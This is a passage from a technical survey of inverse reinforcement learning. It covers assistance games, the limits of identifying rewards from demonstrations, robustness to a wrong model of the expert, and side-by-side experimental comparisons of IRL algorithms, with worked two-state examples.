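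The number of rules grows exponentially with the number of possible rewards. Three drinks and two possible favourites give 3² = 9 rules, but five human actions and ten possible rewards give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, at every step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) use the fact that the human has full information to reduce the computation by an exponential factor without losing optimality. In their solutions to larger problems, the human teaches and the robot interprets the actions as teaching, which earns the human a higher reward.

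*AssistanceZero* (2025) addresses a far larger problem in the same basic setting, which it calls an "assistance game", where a human and an assistant optimise a shared reward. Its Minecraft-based environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters, so no planner could list the goals, let alone a rule for each. The method builds on techniques for solving large games approximately. The framework can therefore be used without an exact solution, though an approximate one does not guarantee that the two policies are the best possible pair.

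### People who play a different game

A more basic objection is that people may not follow the strategy the robot expects. A person who does not think of the demonstration as a lesson will make hot chocolate, and the expected total falls back to 13. Misreading a demonstration can be worse than learning nothing from it. Suppose the robot has learned a different code, also an equilibrium, in which tea means "make coffee" and coffee means "make tea". A coffee lover who knows the code does best by making tea, for a total of 0 + 10 × 2 = 20. But a coffee lover who does not know it and makes coffee will then get ten cups of tea, for a total of 2.

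The shared reward therefore does not solve the problem of multiple equilibria. A robot trained only with a simulated partner that follows its code could score well and still fail with a real person. Malik and colleagues' method helps by letting the planner drop the assumption that the human is rational, but the planner then needs another model of the human's behavior. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) also allows for a partner who responds suboptimally, in a setting where the two agents may have to perform entirely different tasks.

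*AssistanceZero* likewise builds on earlier work on modelling human behaviour, and it samples the possible goals from a distribution fixed in advance. More computing power allows planning over more goals, but it does not correct a wrong model of the person. To check that model, researchers have to test the assistant with people who had no part in its training and do not know what behaviour the model predicts.

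## What demonstrations determine, and what happens when the model of the expert is wrong

Even with a correct model of the expert and an unlimited record of its behaviour, part of the reward remains unknown. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies this part for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy experts. It lists the changes to the reward that leave the expert's policy unchanged and so cannot be detected from its behaviour.

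### What unlimited data leave open

| Change to the reward | Optimal expert | Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy expert with known β |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a constant | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average | Undetectable | Undetectable |
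| Multiplying by a positive number | Undetectable | Detectable |
| Any other change that keeps the same actions optimal | Undetectable | Detectable |

Adding a constant is a special case of potential shaping, in which Φ is the same everywhere. An optimal expert reveals only which actions are best. The two noisy experts also reveal how much better those actions are, because their choice probabilities depend on differences in Q-values. If β is unknown, we again can't determine the scale of the reward, as in the two-state world.

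The result for optimal experts assumes that the expert sometimes takes each optimal action. This rules out the constant reward in the two-state world. The expert never stays in A, so staying must be strictly worse, which requires d = r_B − r_A > 0. In states that an optimal expert never visits, the reward can be anything that is not high enough to make going there worthwhile.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every state–action reward that fits a maximum-entropy expert. Choose any number v(s) for each state and set

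r(s,a) = (1/β) log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′), summing over s′.

The expert's policy is then the maximum-entropy policy for r, and v is its value function. No other rewards fit this policy. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards to find, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n free values, one for each state.

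Suppose that β = 1 and the expert in the two-state world chooses B three times in four. The table lists the two rewards already derived for this expert and a third that fits equally well at the usual discount factor of 0.5. The last column gives the share of choices for B that each reward predicts if the discount factor rises to 0.9.

| | Stay in A | Move to B | Stay in B | Move to A | Choices for B at γ = 0.9 |
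|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State reward | 0 | 0 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 88% |
| Destination reward | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 | 75% |
| Smallest reward | −0.66 | 0.22 | 0.66 | −0.22 | 78% |

The smallest reward is the one with the lowest sum of squares. If the analyst knows that the reward depends only on the state, that leaves just the first row, up to an added constant.

### When the ambiguity starts to matter

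The choice between these rewards does not matter as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay fixed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, under these conditions, all rewards that fit a maximum-entropy expert give the same difference in value between any two policies. In all three rows, for example, moving to B and staying there is worth 2.20 more than staying in A.

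Changing the discount factor breaks this agreement and can even reverse the optimal policy. Let the true reward be 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A. Potential shaping with γ = 0.5, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 3 turns it into 0 for staying in A, 1.5 for moving to B, −0.5 for staying in B and −2 for moving to A. At γ = 0.5, the best policy from A is still to move to B and stay, which earns 1 in total under either reward. At γ = 0.9, the same policy earns −3 under the shaped reward, so a learner with that reward stays in A and earns 0, although moving to B would earn 9 under the true reward.

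If the learner stores the shaping term as a function of the state it actually reaches, potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any transition probabilities, provided the discount factor stays the same. But many methods store one reward for each state and action, with the shaping term averaged over next states under the old transition probabilities. This is why the optimal policy for the reward log π_E still chose "move" in the example where rewiring state A had made "stay" the route to B.

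Rewards that depend on the state reached have a different weakness. Suppose an agent that tries to stay in state A succeeds 99% of the time and slips to B otherwise, with no reward for either outcome. A reward of −1 for staying and 99 for slipping also averages zero, so it produces the same behaviour. If the chance of slipping rises to 2%, that average becomes 1, and other pairs of rewards that averaged zero before the change could now have any average. Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds for every action whose transition probabilities change, however small the change.

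The theorem describes a worst case. It does not apply to rewards that depend only on the state, or on the state and action, because such rewards cannot be shifted between an action's outcomes. A prior or penalty that disfavours large rewards would also count against a reward of 99 for a rare slip.

### Observing the expert in a second environment

Cao and colleagues prove that a maximum-entropy expert's behaviour under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines a state–action reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are too similar to determine the reward if one shaping potential in the first and another in the second lead to the same altered reward.

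In the two-state world with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, two such potentials v and w would have to satisfy

v(s) − 0.5v(s′) = w(s) − 0.9w(s′)

for every s and s′. Comparing the two actions in one state gives 0.5[v(B) − v(A)] = 0.9[w(B) − w(A)]. Comparing the two states for one destination gives v(B) − v(A) = w(B) − w(A). Both can hold only if v and w are constant, so the only remaining ambiguity is a constant. An expert who chooses B 88% of the time at γ = 0.9 has the state reward.

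The theorem assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. If the second discount factor were 0.51, the state reward would predict 75.4% and the destination reward 75%. Telling them apart would then take roughly 1,000 times as many observations as at 0.9. Cao and colleagues warn that estimation errors can make the result unstable when the equations for v and w are nearly redundant.

A single environment can be enough if the expert has a known deadline and its reward stays the same over time. On the last step, the expert considers only the immediate reward, so it chooses B 50% of the time under the state reward and 75% under the destination reward. Cao and colleagues show that in a deterministic world where the agent can stay put at the start, the horizon needs to be only one step longer than the route to the farthest state, so two steps are enough here.

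These methods need an expert whose choices vary smoothly with the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends its results on identifying a reward from several experts to cover other smooth incentives to randomise, but not to deterministic experts or those who usually take the best action and occasionally a random one. Such experts show which action is best but not how much better it is. For example, an optimal expert in the two-state world would move to B under either discount factor, with either the state reward or the destination reward. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed that observing such an expert in a series of well-chosen environments can still determine a state reward up to its scale and an added constant.

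### Estimating the whole set or choosing one member

If no second environment is available, a learner can estimate the whole set of feasible rewards and choose one later. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, describe a recent shift in research towards this approach, but they see no consensus on how to pick a reward from the set.

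The reward estimate depends on how well the learner knows the expert's policy and the transition probabilities. Suppose an expert takes a guaranteed reward of 1 over a gamble that pays x with probability q and nothing otherwise. If the expert is optimal, x is at most 1/q, which is 2 when q is 0.5. A learner that estimates q from 100 observed gambles has a standard error of 0.05, so its estimate of this upper limit typically falls between 1.8 and 2.2. Halving the error takes about 400 observations, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations.

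In larger problems, an error in one transition probability also affects the values of earlier states. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how many samples are needed. Some of this research assumes a generative model, which lets the learner sample the outcome of any action in any state. It includes lower bounds on the number of samples any algorithm needs. Other work uses only recorded data and has to assume that the data cover the relevant states and actions.

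To act in a new environment, the learner still needs one policy. Lazzati and Metelli compare three kinds of method for choosing it. "Best-case" methods plan for an arbitrary feasible reward. "Worst-case" methods minimise the largest shortfall over the feasible rewards within some bound, which can be overly cautious and is generally hard to compute. "On-average" methods, which include Ramachandran and Amir's, minimise the expected shortfall under a prior.

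Lazzati and Metelli show that even a uniform prior over rewards can favour some policies over others. Suppose an agent can go left to one prize or right to a room with two, all three prizes are equally far away, and their values have independent uniform priors. There are four deterministic policies, each consisting of a direction and a choice of prize in the room. The two that go left each have a prior probability of 1/6, and the two that go right each have 1/3. The prior probability that the agent goes right is therefore 2/3, because that side has more prizes.

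In September 2025, Lazzati and Metelli proposed replacing the uniform prior with one that does not favour any policy the expert might demonstrate, and planning for the centroid, or average, of the resulting bounded part of the feasible set. As with a posterior mean, planning for the average reward minimises the average shortfall. They derive a closed-form expression for the centroid under each of the three models of the expert, so the learner can estimate it from recorded demonstrations without a sampler. They treat a new cost as a constraint rather than a penalty, so the centroid's scale does not affect the chosen policy.

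However, this kind of neutrality depends on where the demonstrations took place. Adding a third prize to the room would change the number of policies and therefore the prior over the original prizes, even though the agent's preferences would stay the same.

Belomestny and colleagues select a reward by least squares instead, and they say this picks a representative reward without removing the ambiguity. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that change over time and choose the explanation with the fewest changes.

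The three families of IRL methods make this choice less explicitly. A Bayesian learner makes it through its prior. If the four rewards in the two-state table have independent Gaussian priors centred on zero, the smallest of the perfectly fitting rewards is the most probable, and the posterior stays as wide as the prior in directions the data do not constrain. A prior that allows only state rewards leads to the first row instead.

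Gradient ascent on the maximum-entropy likelihood, with a separate weight for each state and action, also ends at the smallest reward if all the weights start at zero. This is because the gradient has no component in the direction of potential shaping. If the weights started at the destination reward, they would not change, because that reward already fits. Syed and Schapire's game returns a policy instead of choosing a row. The policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert under every reward the analyst allows, but only in the environment where the expert acted.

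### Which errors a model of the expert can tolerate

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how the expert chooses. People do not follow any of the three standard models exactly, and a good fit does not prove that a model is right. Cao and colleagues' formula implies that any policy that gives every action a positive probability is exactly the maximum-entropy policy for some reward. Data from a second environment provide a partial check, because there may be no single reward that explains the policies in both environments. In the two-state world, the two environments together supply four probabilities, while the reward has only three unknowns once we set the constant aside.

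*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) defines when a wrong behavioural model does no harm. A behavioural model maps a reward to a policy. The expert follows a model g, but the learner assumes a model f, so with unlimited data the learner infers a reward R_h for which f(R_h) equals g(R*), where R* is the true reward. Skalse and Abate call f robust to g if R_h is always equivalent to R*. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f leads to an equivalent reward when the expert does follow f, and that the expert never behaves in a way that f rules out.

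Under these conditions, f is robust to g exactly when the expert behaves as f would predict for some equivalent reward. This has different consequences for each model:

- The optimality model tolerates no errors. Two rewards with the same optimal policies lead to the same prediction, so there is no different behaviour that it could interpret correctly.
- The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models tolerate a wrong β if the user needs only the ranking of policies. An expert with β = 10 behaves exactly like one with β = 2 and rewards five times as large, which give the same ranking.
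- The Boltzmann model tolerates much more if the user needs only the optimal policy. The expert can choose actions in any proportions, provided that it sometimes takes every action and takes the optimal ones most often.

A learner that assumes the wrong model of the expert can infer a reward that does not exist. Suppose an expert with β = 1 chooses between two rooms, neither of which contains any reward. The left room offers one action and the right room offers ten, and the task ends after the expert takes one. A maximum-entropy expert values having more actions available, so it values the right room at ln 10, or 2.30, and at γ = 0.5 it goes there 76% of the time. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert will conclude that the right room contains a reward of 2.30.

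### How large the error can be

This definition treats every non-equivalent reward as equally wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore replaces equivalence with a distance and calls a model ε-robust if R_h is always within ε of R*.

Ordinary distance between rewards would be a misleading measure of how differently they rank policies. In the two-state world, the rewards (0, 0.01) and (0.01, 0) are only 0.014 apart but rank the policies in opposite orders. The rewards (0, 1) and (0, 100) give the same ranking even though they are 99 apart. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance called STARC. To compute it, they replace each reward with the smallest reward that differs from it only by shaping and by shifts between outcomes, rescale that reward to length one, and halve the distance between the two results. The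 STARC distance is zero if and only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order. For state rewards in the two-state world, it is 0 if the two values of d have the same sign, 1 if they have opposite signs, and 0.5 if only one of them is zero.

Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. For example, an expert with β = 2 and d = 0.02 chooses B 50.5% of the time. If a slight habit lowers this to 49.5%, the learner infers d = −0.02, and the STARC distance rises to 1. But acting on the inferred reward loses very little true reward, because the expert is nearly indifferent between the states. STARC removes the scale of the reward, so a large distance shows that the ranking is wrong but not how much reward a mistake would lose.

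A wrong discount factor can do more damage. With γ = 0.5, an expert behaves identically under the true reward of 1 for each step in B and under the shaped reward with Φ(B) = 3. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 must therefore return the same reward in both cases. But at γ = 0.9 the true reward favours B and the shaped reward favours A, so whichever state the learner favours will be wrong in one of the two cases.

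Restricting the learner to state rewards helps in this small world, where behaviour depends only on the product βγd. If the learner assumes γ = 0.9 when the true value is 0.5, this only shrinks its estimate of d to 56% of the true value. The restriction is not enough in larger worlds. Suppose an optimal expert with γ = 0.5 takes a reward of 1 now rather than 3 two steps later, because the later reward is worth only 0.75 to it now. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that the later reward is at most 1.23.

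A wrong model of the dynamics has a similar effect. If an expert takes a detour because a ledge is slippery, a learner whose model leaves out the slipping will infer that the expert dislikes the ledge. It may then avoid dry ledges too. When rewards depend on the state reached, an error of one percentage point in the dynamics model can leave an action's expected reward completely undetermined, as the earlier slipping example shows.

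### A wrong β in the two-state world

Fitting the likelihood with the wrong β gives an estimate of d equal to its true value times the ratio of the true β to the assumed one. For example, if the expert has β = 2 and d = 1, a learner that assumes β = 10 estimates d at 0.2, and one that assumes β = 1 estimates it at 2.

With the earlier penalty of 0.3 per move, the first learner would wrongly stay in A. If the penalty were 1.5 per move, the second learner would wrongly move to B and lose 0.5.

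If the learner assumes the wrong β, its posterior also has the wrong width. After observing 100 actions, a learner that assumes β = 10 and starts with a wide prior has a posterior centred near 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.045. The true value of 1 lies about 18 standard deviations away. More data would narrow the posterior around the wrong value.

With few candidate rewards, overestimating the expert's reliability causes a different distortion, in which the learner treats an ordinary mistake as strong evidence that the expert is indifferent. For example, the earlier prior gives d = −1, 0 and 1 equal probability, and the record contains three choices of B and one mistaken decision to stay in A. With β = 2, the probability of d = 1 is 58%. With β = 10, a mistake at d = 1 is so unlikely that this probability falls to 9%, and the learner is 91% sure that the expert has no preference.

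Putting a prior on β, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis do, lets the learner represent this uncertainty, but observing more behaviour of the same kind cannot resolve it. The learner can identify β if it also knows the size of a penalty the expert faces. For example, if each move is known to reduce the expert's reward by 0.3, the log-odds of choosing B are 0.6β higher from B than from A, and the learner can calculate β from the difference. Learning the whole behavioural model from the data is harder. Skalse and Abate report that Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest joint explanation is not enough to recover both the reward and the behavioural model from one data set.

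### Whether worst-case methods escape the problem

Syed and Schapire's guarantee does not use β or require the expert to be optimal. The algorithm needs only the expert's feature expectations, which it can measure regardless of why the expert behaves as it does, so a wrong model of the expert's choices cannot invalidate the guarantee.

But the guarantee gives us less than a reward would. Suppose that B is better, with d = 1, but the expert stays in A out of habit. A Boltzmann learner infers that A is better. If each state has its own feature, Syed and Schapire's apprentice also stays in A, which satisfies the guarantee. The apprentice moves to B only if the analyst's choice of features already implies that B is good.

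The game-theoretic method replaces an assumption about how the expert chooses with one about which features matter and whether each raises or lowers the reward. It can still fail if the dynamics model is wrong, because the learner uses that model to predict the feature expectations of its own policies. A wrong discount factor changes the relative weights of early and late rewards, so a policy that beats the expert at γ = 0.5 can do worse than the expert at γ = 0.9.

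Using the feasible set in a new environment again requires an assumption about the expert. Huang, Wu and colleagues' worst-case method, for instance, needs a limit on how far the expert falls short of optimal. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, while one that is too high leaves the agent guarding against rewards that the expert's behaviour makes implausible.

### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

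Kim and colleagues' feasible-set method, published in May 2026, makes the same kind of assumption for a group of demonstrators, none of whom need to be optimal. It keeps only the rewards consistent with the limit the analyst sets for each demonstrator.

For example, suppose the state rewards in the two-state world are non-negative and sum to one, and returns are per-step averages that give earlier steps more weight. The true reward is (0.35, 0.65), and the only demonstrator alternates between A and B. The best policy earns 0.5 and the demonstrator earns 0.45. If the analyst assumes the demonstrator falls short of the best policy by at most 0.05, the feasible rewards have r_A between 0.35 and 0.575. Some of these wrongly favour A, but under each of them the policy that is optimal under the true reward earns at most 0.075 less than the best policy for that reward.

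Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set always shrinks if the new demonstrator's limit is below α/m, where m is the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of time the new one spends on other pairs. This can be demanding, since with 50 pairs already visited and 10% of the time spent on others, the limit has to be below 0.002. That figure is small partly because they scale the rewards to sum to one.

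They also bound how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any reward in the final set. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a low average limit. The other requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit rules it out. This can happen even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, when different demonstrators are good at different parts of a task.

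Likelihood methods have no such guarantee. They tend to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, even when they do it because of a shared mistake. Kim and colleagues construct examples in which their own bound becomes as small as desired, while the error stays fixed for both a maximum-entropy method with a separate β for each demonstrator and a method based on ranking the demonstrators. They report that their method outperforms the baselines in gridworlds and in fine-tuning language models, consistent with the theory.

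Both guarantees assume that the declared limits do not exclude the true reward. In the two-state example, lowering the demonstrator's limit from 0.05 to 0.02 narrows the range for r_A to between 0.44 and 0.53. The estimate looks more precise but now excludes the true value of 0.35, and nothing in the demonstrations would reveal the error. With several demonstrators, limits that are much too low may leave no reward that satisfies them all, which would at least expose the error.

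## The formulations in common terms and in side-by-side tests

Most IRL algorithms look for a reward that fits the demonstrations, and many add a preference for some rewards over others. Choi and Kim use this common structure to express five earlier algorithms as MAP estimates, including gradient methods and Syed and Schapire's game. They replace the Boltzmann likelihood with a more general one,

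P(O|R) ∝ exp(βf(O,R)),

where the compatibility function f measures how well the demonstrations O fit the reward R. The log of the posterior is then βf plus the log of the prior, up to a constant. An algorithm that maximises a measure of fit minus a penalty therefore finds the peak of some posterior.

### Five algorithms as MAP estimates

Choi and Kim need four compatibility functions:

f_V = V̂_E(R) − V*(R)

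f_G = minᵢ [μᵢ(π_R) − μ_E,i]

f_J = −Σ ρ_E(s) [π̃_R(a|s) − π_E(a|s)]², summing over s and a

f_E = log P_MaxEnt(O|R).

V̂_E is the expert's average return in the demonstrations, π_R is an optimal policy for R, and π̃_R is a smooth version of π_R, such as the Boltzmann policy.

| Algorithm | Function | What the function measures | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for recorded trajectories | f_V | How far the expert's return falls short of the best possible return | Uniform |
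| Maximum-margin planning, without its loss function | f_V or its square | The same shortfall | Gaussian |
| MWAL | f_G | The learner's margin over the expert on its worst feature | Uniform |
| Policy matching | f_J | The squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities | Uniform |
| Maximum entropy | f_E | The log-probability of the recorded trajectories | Uniform |

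Maximum-margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, looks for the reward that best separates the expert's policy from all others. In its squared version, the shortfall needs a minus sign because squaring makes negative numbers positive. The paper omits this sign.

The functions behave differently in the two-state world. The next table uses β = 2, the expert's exact feature expectations, and the three actions from the earlier example.

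| | d = −1 | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_V | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f_G | −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f_J | −1.07 | −0.50 | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| f_E | −3.94 | −2.08 | −0.94 | −0.38 |

With a uniform prior, f_V reaches its maximum at every reward in the feasible set, including the constant ones. f_G does too, except that its value for a constant reward depends on which of the equally good policies the planner returns. f_J and f_E keep rising with d, so their MAP estimates lie at the largest d the prior allows.

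Combining f_V with a zero-mean Gaussian prior gives a useless answer, because both terms are highest when every reward is zero. Full maximum-margin planning avoids this with a loss function, omitted from the theorem, that requires a larger margin over policies that differ more from the expert's.

### What the translation loses

Under the theorem, the point estimate stays the same. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2015) restate the theorem for exact solutions of the earlier algorithms, so it does not cover a run that stops early or gets stuck in a local optimum.

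This formulation does not reliably determine the posterior's spread. With a uniform prior, changing β in the general likelihood makes the posterior wider or narrower without moving its peak, and the original algorithms give no way to tell which width is right. More data may not narrow the posterior. f_V, f_G and f_J depend on averages over the demonstrations, so a thousand trajectories give exactly the same posterior as ten with the same averages. f_E sums log-probabilities, so its posterior narrows as demonstrations are added.

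For MWAL, the translation also loses the mixed policy and its guarantee. Suppose a cautious policy beats the expert by 3 on safety and falls short by 1 on speed, while a bold policy does the reverse. MWAL can mix them equally and beat the expert by 1 on both features. Choi and Kim consider only deterministic policies, so their version cannot mix the two. If no other deterministic policy does better than these two on its worst feature, the MAP estimate leads to a policy that is worse than the expert on either speed or safety.

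### The same update in different forms

*Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2008) had already put five IRL algorithms into a common notation, comparing their update rules instead of their posteriors. For a linear reward, the gradient of f_V is μ_E − μ(π_R), the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's. Adding a multiple of this difference to the weights gives an IRL version of the perceptron, an early algorithm for training classifiers. MWAL uses the same difference but updates the weights by multiplication instead of addition.

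Suppose the weights in the two-state world are (0.5, 0.5) and the planner returns "stay in A". The difference in feature expectations is (−1, 1). With a step size of 0.1, the additive update gives (0.4, 0.6). Multiplying the weights by e^−0.1 and e^0.1 and rescaling them to sum to one gives (0.45, 0.55).

MWAL's average weights therefore approach the maximum of f_V over the admissible rewards, although Choi and Kim list the algorithm under f_G. The function f_V describes the reward player's side of the game, and f_G describes the policy player's.

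Maximum-entropy IRL also updates the reward using the difference between the expert's and the learner's feature expectations, but it computes the learner's from a randomised policy. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) writes this method as a game between reward and policy, much as Ho and Ermon did when they derived GAIL. The same maximum-entropy problem can therefore be described as either gradient-based or game-theoretic.

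### Scoring a comparison

Arora and Doshi consider several ways to measure the accuracy of IRL. The distance between the learned and true rewards can mislead, because doubling every reward changes the distance but not the optimal policy. The share of states in which the learned policy agrees with the expert's can also mislead, because a single wrong action may ruin the task. They prefer the value loss, which is how much less reward the learned policy earns than the expert's under the true reward function. Computing it requires knowing the true reward function, so researchers can use it only in tests where they chose that function themselves.

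### Choi and Kim's gridworlds

Choi and Kim compared methods on grids of 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 cells, where each move failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. They divided each grid into square regions and gave each region its own weight. The learner saw 10 trajectories of 50 steps, and the table shows the value loss averaged over 10 such data sets. Dashes mark problems for which Choi and Kim give no sampling results.

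| Method | Given the true prior? | 24 × 24, 36 weights | 24 × 24, 576 weights | 32 × 32, 1,024 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy matching, natural gradient | No | 2.49 | 8.74 | 10.97 |
| Policy matching, plain gradient | No | 0.15 | 0.51 | 1.91 |
| Maximum entropy | No | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.91 |
| Maximum-margin planning | Yes | 10.74 | 13.72 | 8.87 |
| Posterior mean, uniform prior | No | 1.38 | – | – |
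| Posterior mean, Gaussian prior | Yes | 2.21 | – | – |
| MAP, Boltzmann likelihood, uniform prior | No | 0.13 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| MAP, Boltzmann likelihood, Gaussian prior | Yes | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| MAP, f_E, Gaussian prior | Yes | 0.19 | 0.42 | 1.88 |
| MAP, f_J, Gaussian prior | Yes | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1.21 |

The natural-gradient and plain-gradient versions of policy matching have the same objective, but with 36 weights the natural-gradient version loses 17 times as much value. Choi and Kim suggest that the natural gradient's measure of distance works poorly when there are many weights. In Neu and Szepesvári's own tests, the natural gradient had often done better than the plain one. An algorithm's search method can therefore matter more than the family it belongs to.

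The true prior was the Gaussian distribution from which the experimenters drew the weights, and it helped most in the larger problems. Adding it to policy matching slightly raised the loss with 36 weights, from 0.15 to 0.17, but cut it from 1.91 to 1.21 with 1,024 weights, since 500 recorded steps give little information about most of the weights. A user with real demonstrations would not have this prior.

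Choi and Kim say their MAP method was consistently better than the posterior mean, both in value loss and in distance from the true weights. Their results support this for the Gaussian prior. But with the uniform prior, the posterior mean was closer to the true weights in all four problems where they ran both methods. It also had lower value loss in one of them, a 32-by-32 grid with 64 weights (0.35 against 1.63).

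The paper also reports that the methods with the true prior found weights close to the true ones. The errors of maximum-margin planning and the three Gaussian MAP methods were between 2.30 and 2.40 with 576 weights, and between 3.11 and 3.17 with 1,024. The paper gives the true weights a variance of 0.1. If 0.1 was actually the standard deviation, setting every weight to zero would have produced errors of about 2.4 and 3.2, so the apparent accuracy would come mostly from the prior pulling the weights towards zero. This might also explain why maximum-margin planning had such a small weight error but such a poor policy.

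On the 24-by-24 grid, the sampler took much longer to converge than the MAP method, and the gap widened as the number of weights rose. Choi and Kim plotted the sampler's progress over about 80 seconds for 36 weights and 800 seconds for 144. The sampler needed many more iterations and had to solve an MDP in each one. Storing old policies and gradients made the MAP method 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. These timings are for the samplers of 2011, and ValueWalk has since removed the need to solve an MDP in each iteration.

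In the car race, both methods started from a prior centred on the true weight for reaching the goal, and both overestimated the fast expert's weight on high speed. The true weight was 0.10, while the MAP estimate was 0.29 and the mean was 0.32.

### Sailing and structured gridworlds

Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared two gradient methods, maximum likelihood and policy matching, with MWAL. They argue that gridworlds with random rewards are too easy because a learner only needs to find the goal. In one of their own grids, the agent had to follow a narrow passage beside a pit, and in the other it had to keep to certain paths.

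All three methods came close to the expert in both grids when the learner fully computed the derivatives of the Q-values. In the narrow passage, maximum likelihood earned 0.987 to the expert's 0.996, and policy matching and MWAL each earned more than 0.95. These two got stuck in poor solutions more often than maximum likelihood did, which left the agent in the pit or slow to leave it. This is unsurprising for policy matching, because its squared error flattens out when the current reward is badly wrong.

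The methods differed much more clearly on the sailing problem. The learner received 5,120 expert trajectories and had to infer six weights. Five were between −1 and −4, and the sixth, for sailing into the wind, was −100,000. Ratia and colleagues computed the derivatives in three ways: repeatedly applying the fixed-point equation, inverting a matrix, and applying the equation only once. The expert's return was −11.76.

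| Return after 100 iterations | Repeated steps | Matrix inverse | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −11.76 | −11.76 | −11.76 |
| Policy matching | −1,630 | −2,035 | −416 |
| MWAL | −15,440 | −395 | −16,814 |

For maximum likelihood, the faster ways of computing derivatives cut the running time from 332 seconds to 53 with the matrix inverse and 35 with one step, with no loss of return. Holding the policy fixed is exact away from the kinks in Q*, so the matrix inverse solves the same equation as the repeated steps, and only the one-step version is an approximation. Ratia and colleagues, however, describe the matrix method as an approximation that ignores how the policy responds to a small change in the reward.

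MWAL's results are hard to interpret. Its return differed by a factor of 39 between two ways of solving the same equation, and Ratia and colleagues say the effect needs further investigation. They also scored each method by the optimal policy for its final reward. MWAL's guarantee covers its mixture of policies, not that single policy, so the test does not measure the performance that MWAL guarantees.

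The sailing results also support Arora and Doshi's preference for value loss. Policy matching with the one-step derivative and maximum likelihood with the matrix inverse both chose the expert's action in 93.91% of states. But policy matching's return was 35 times worse because a few of its mistakes sent the boat into the wind.

### Parsing sentences

In their parsing experiments, Neu and Szepesvári used human annotations instead of a simulated expert. A parser works out the grammatical structure of a sentence as a tree. They treated each partly built tree as a state, each application of a grammar rule as an action, and the rule's score as the reward, so the best tree is the one with the highest total reward. The expert's trajectories are the correct trees in the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper text.

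The experiments took about 30,000 hours of processor time. Maximum-margin planning, maximum entropy and policy matching did significantly better than the perceptron, MWAL and Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, which were almost indistinguishable. MWAL's ability to outperform a poor expert is of little use here because the target is the correct tree. In most of Choi and Kim's gridworlds, by contrast, maximum-margin planning was the worst method, which they attribute to the small amount of training data.

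On a single test set, policy matching reduced the parsing error by 26.46% and maximum entropy by 20.73%. When Neu and Szepesvári repeated the comparison with cross-validation, which tests on different parts of the data in turn, they found no statistically significant difference between the two. Many other IRL comparisons report gaps of this size from only a few runs.

### Tests with neural networks

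*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) tests a maximum-likelihood method with neural-network rewards against GAIL, f-IRL, IQ-Learn and direct imitation. Direct imitation did poorly with limited data, and IQ-Learn's training was unstable. The paper omits AIRL from its results because AIRL performed poorly throughout, despite extensive tuning. Fu and colleagues, however, had found AIRL about as good as GAIL when the environment did not change. Results for adversarial methods evidently depend heavily on the implementation and settings.

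Bajgar and colleagues also included direct imitation in their tests of QVIRL. In Pong it scored 19.1 points, close to both QVIRL and IQ-Learn. All the methods eventually reached the expert's level in the other two tasks, with 15 demonstrations in the spacecraft task and 3 in the highway task. A task that direct imitation can solve is a weak test of how well the other methods infer rewards.

### The families side by side

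The table summarises the methods for a single expert. It leaves out games between demonstrators, which pose a different inference problem.

| | Bayesian | Gradient-based | Game-theoretic |
|---|---|---|---|
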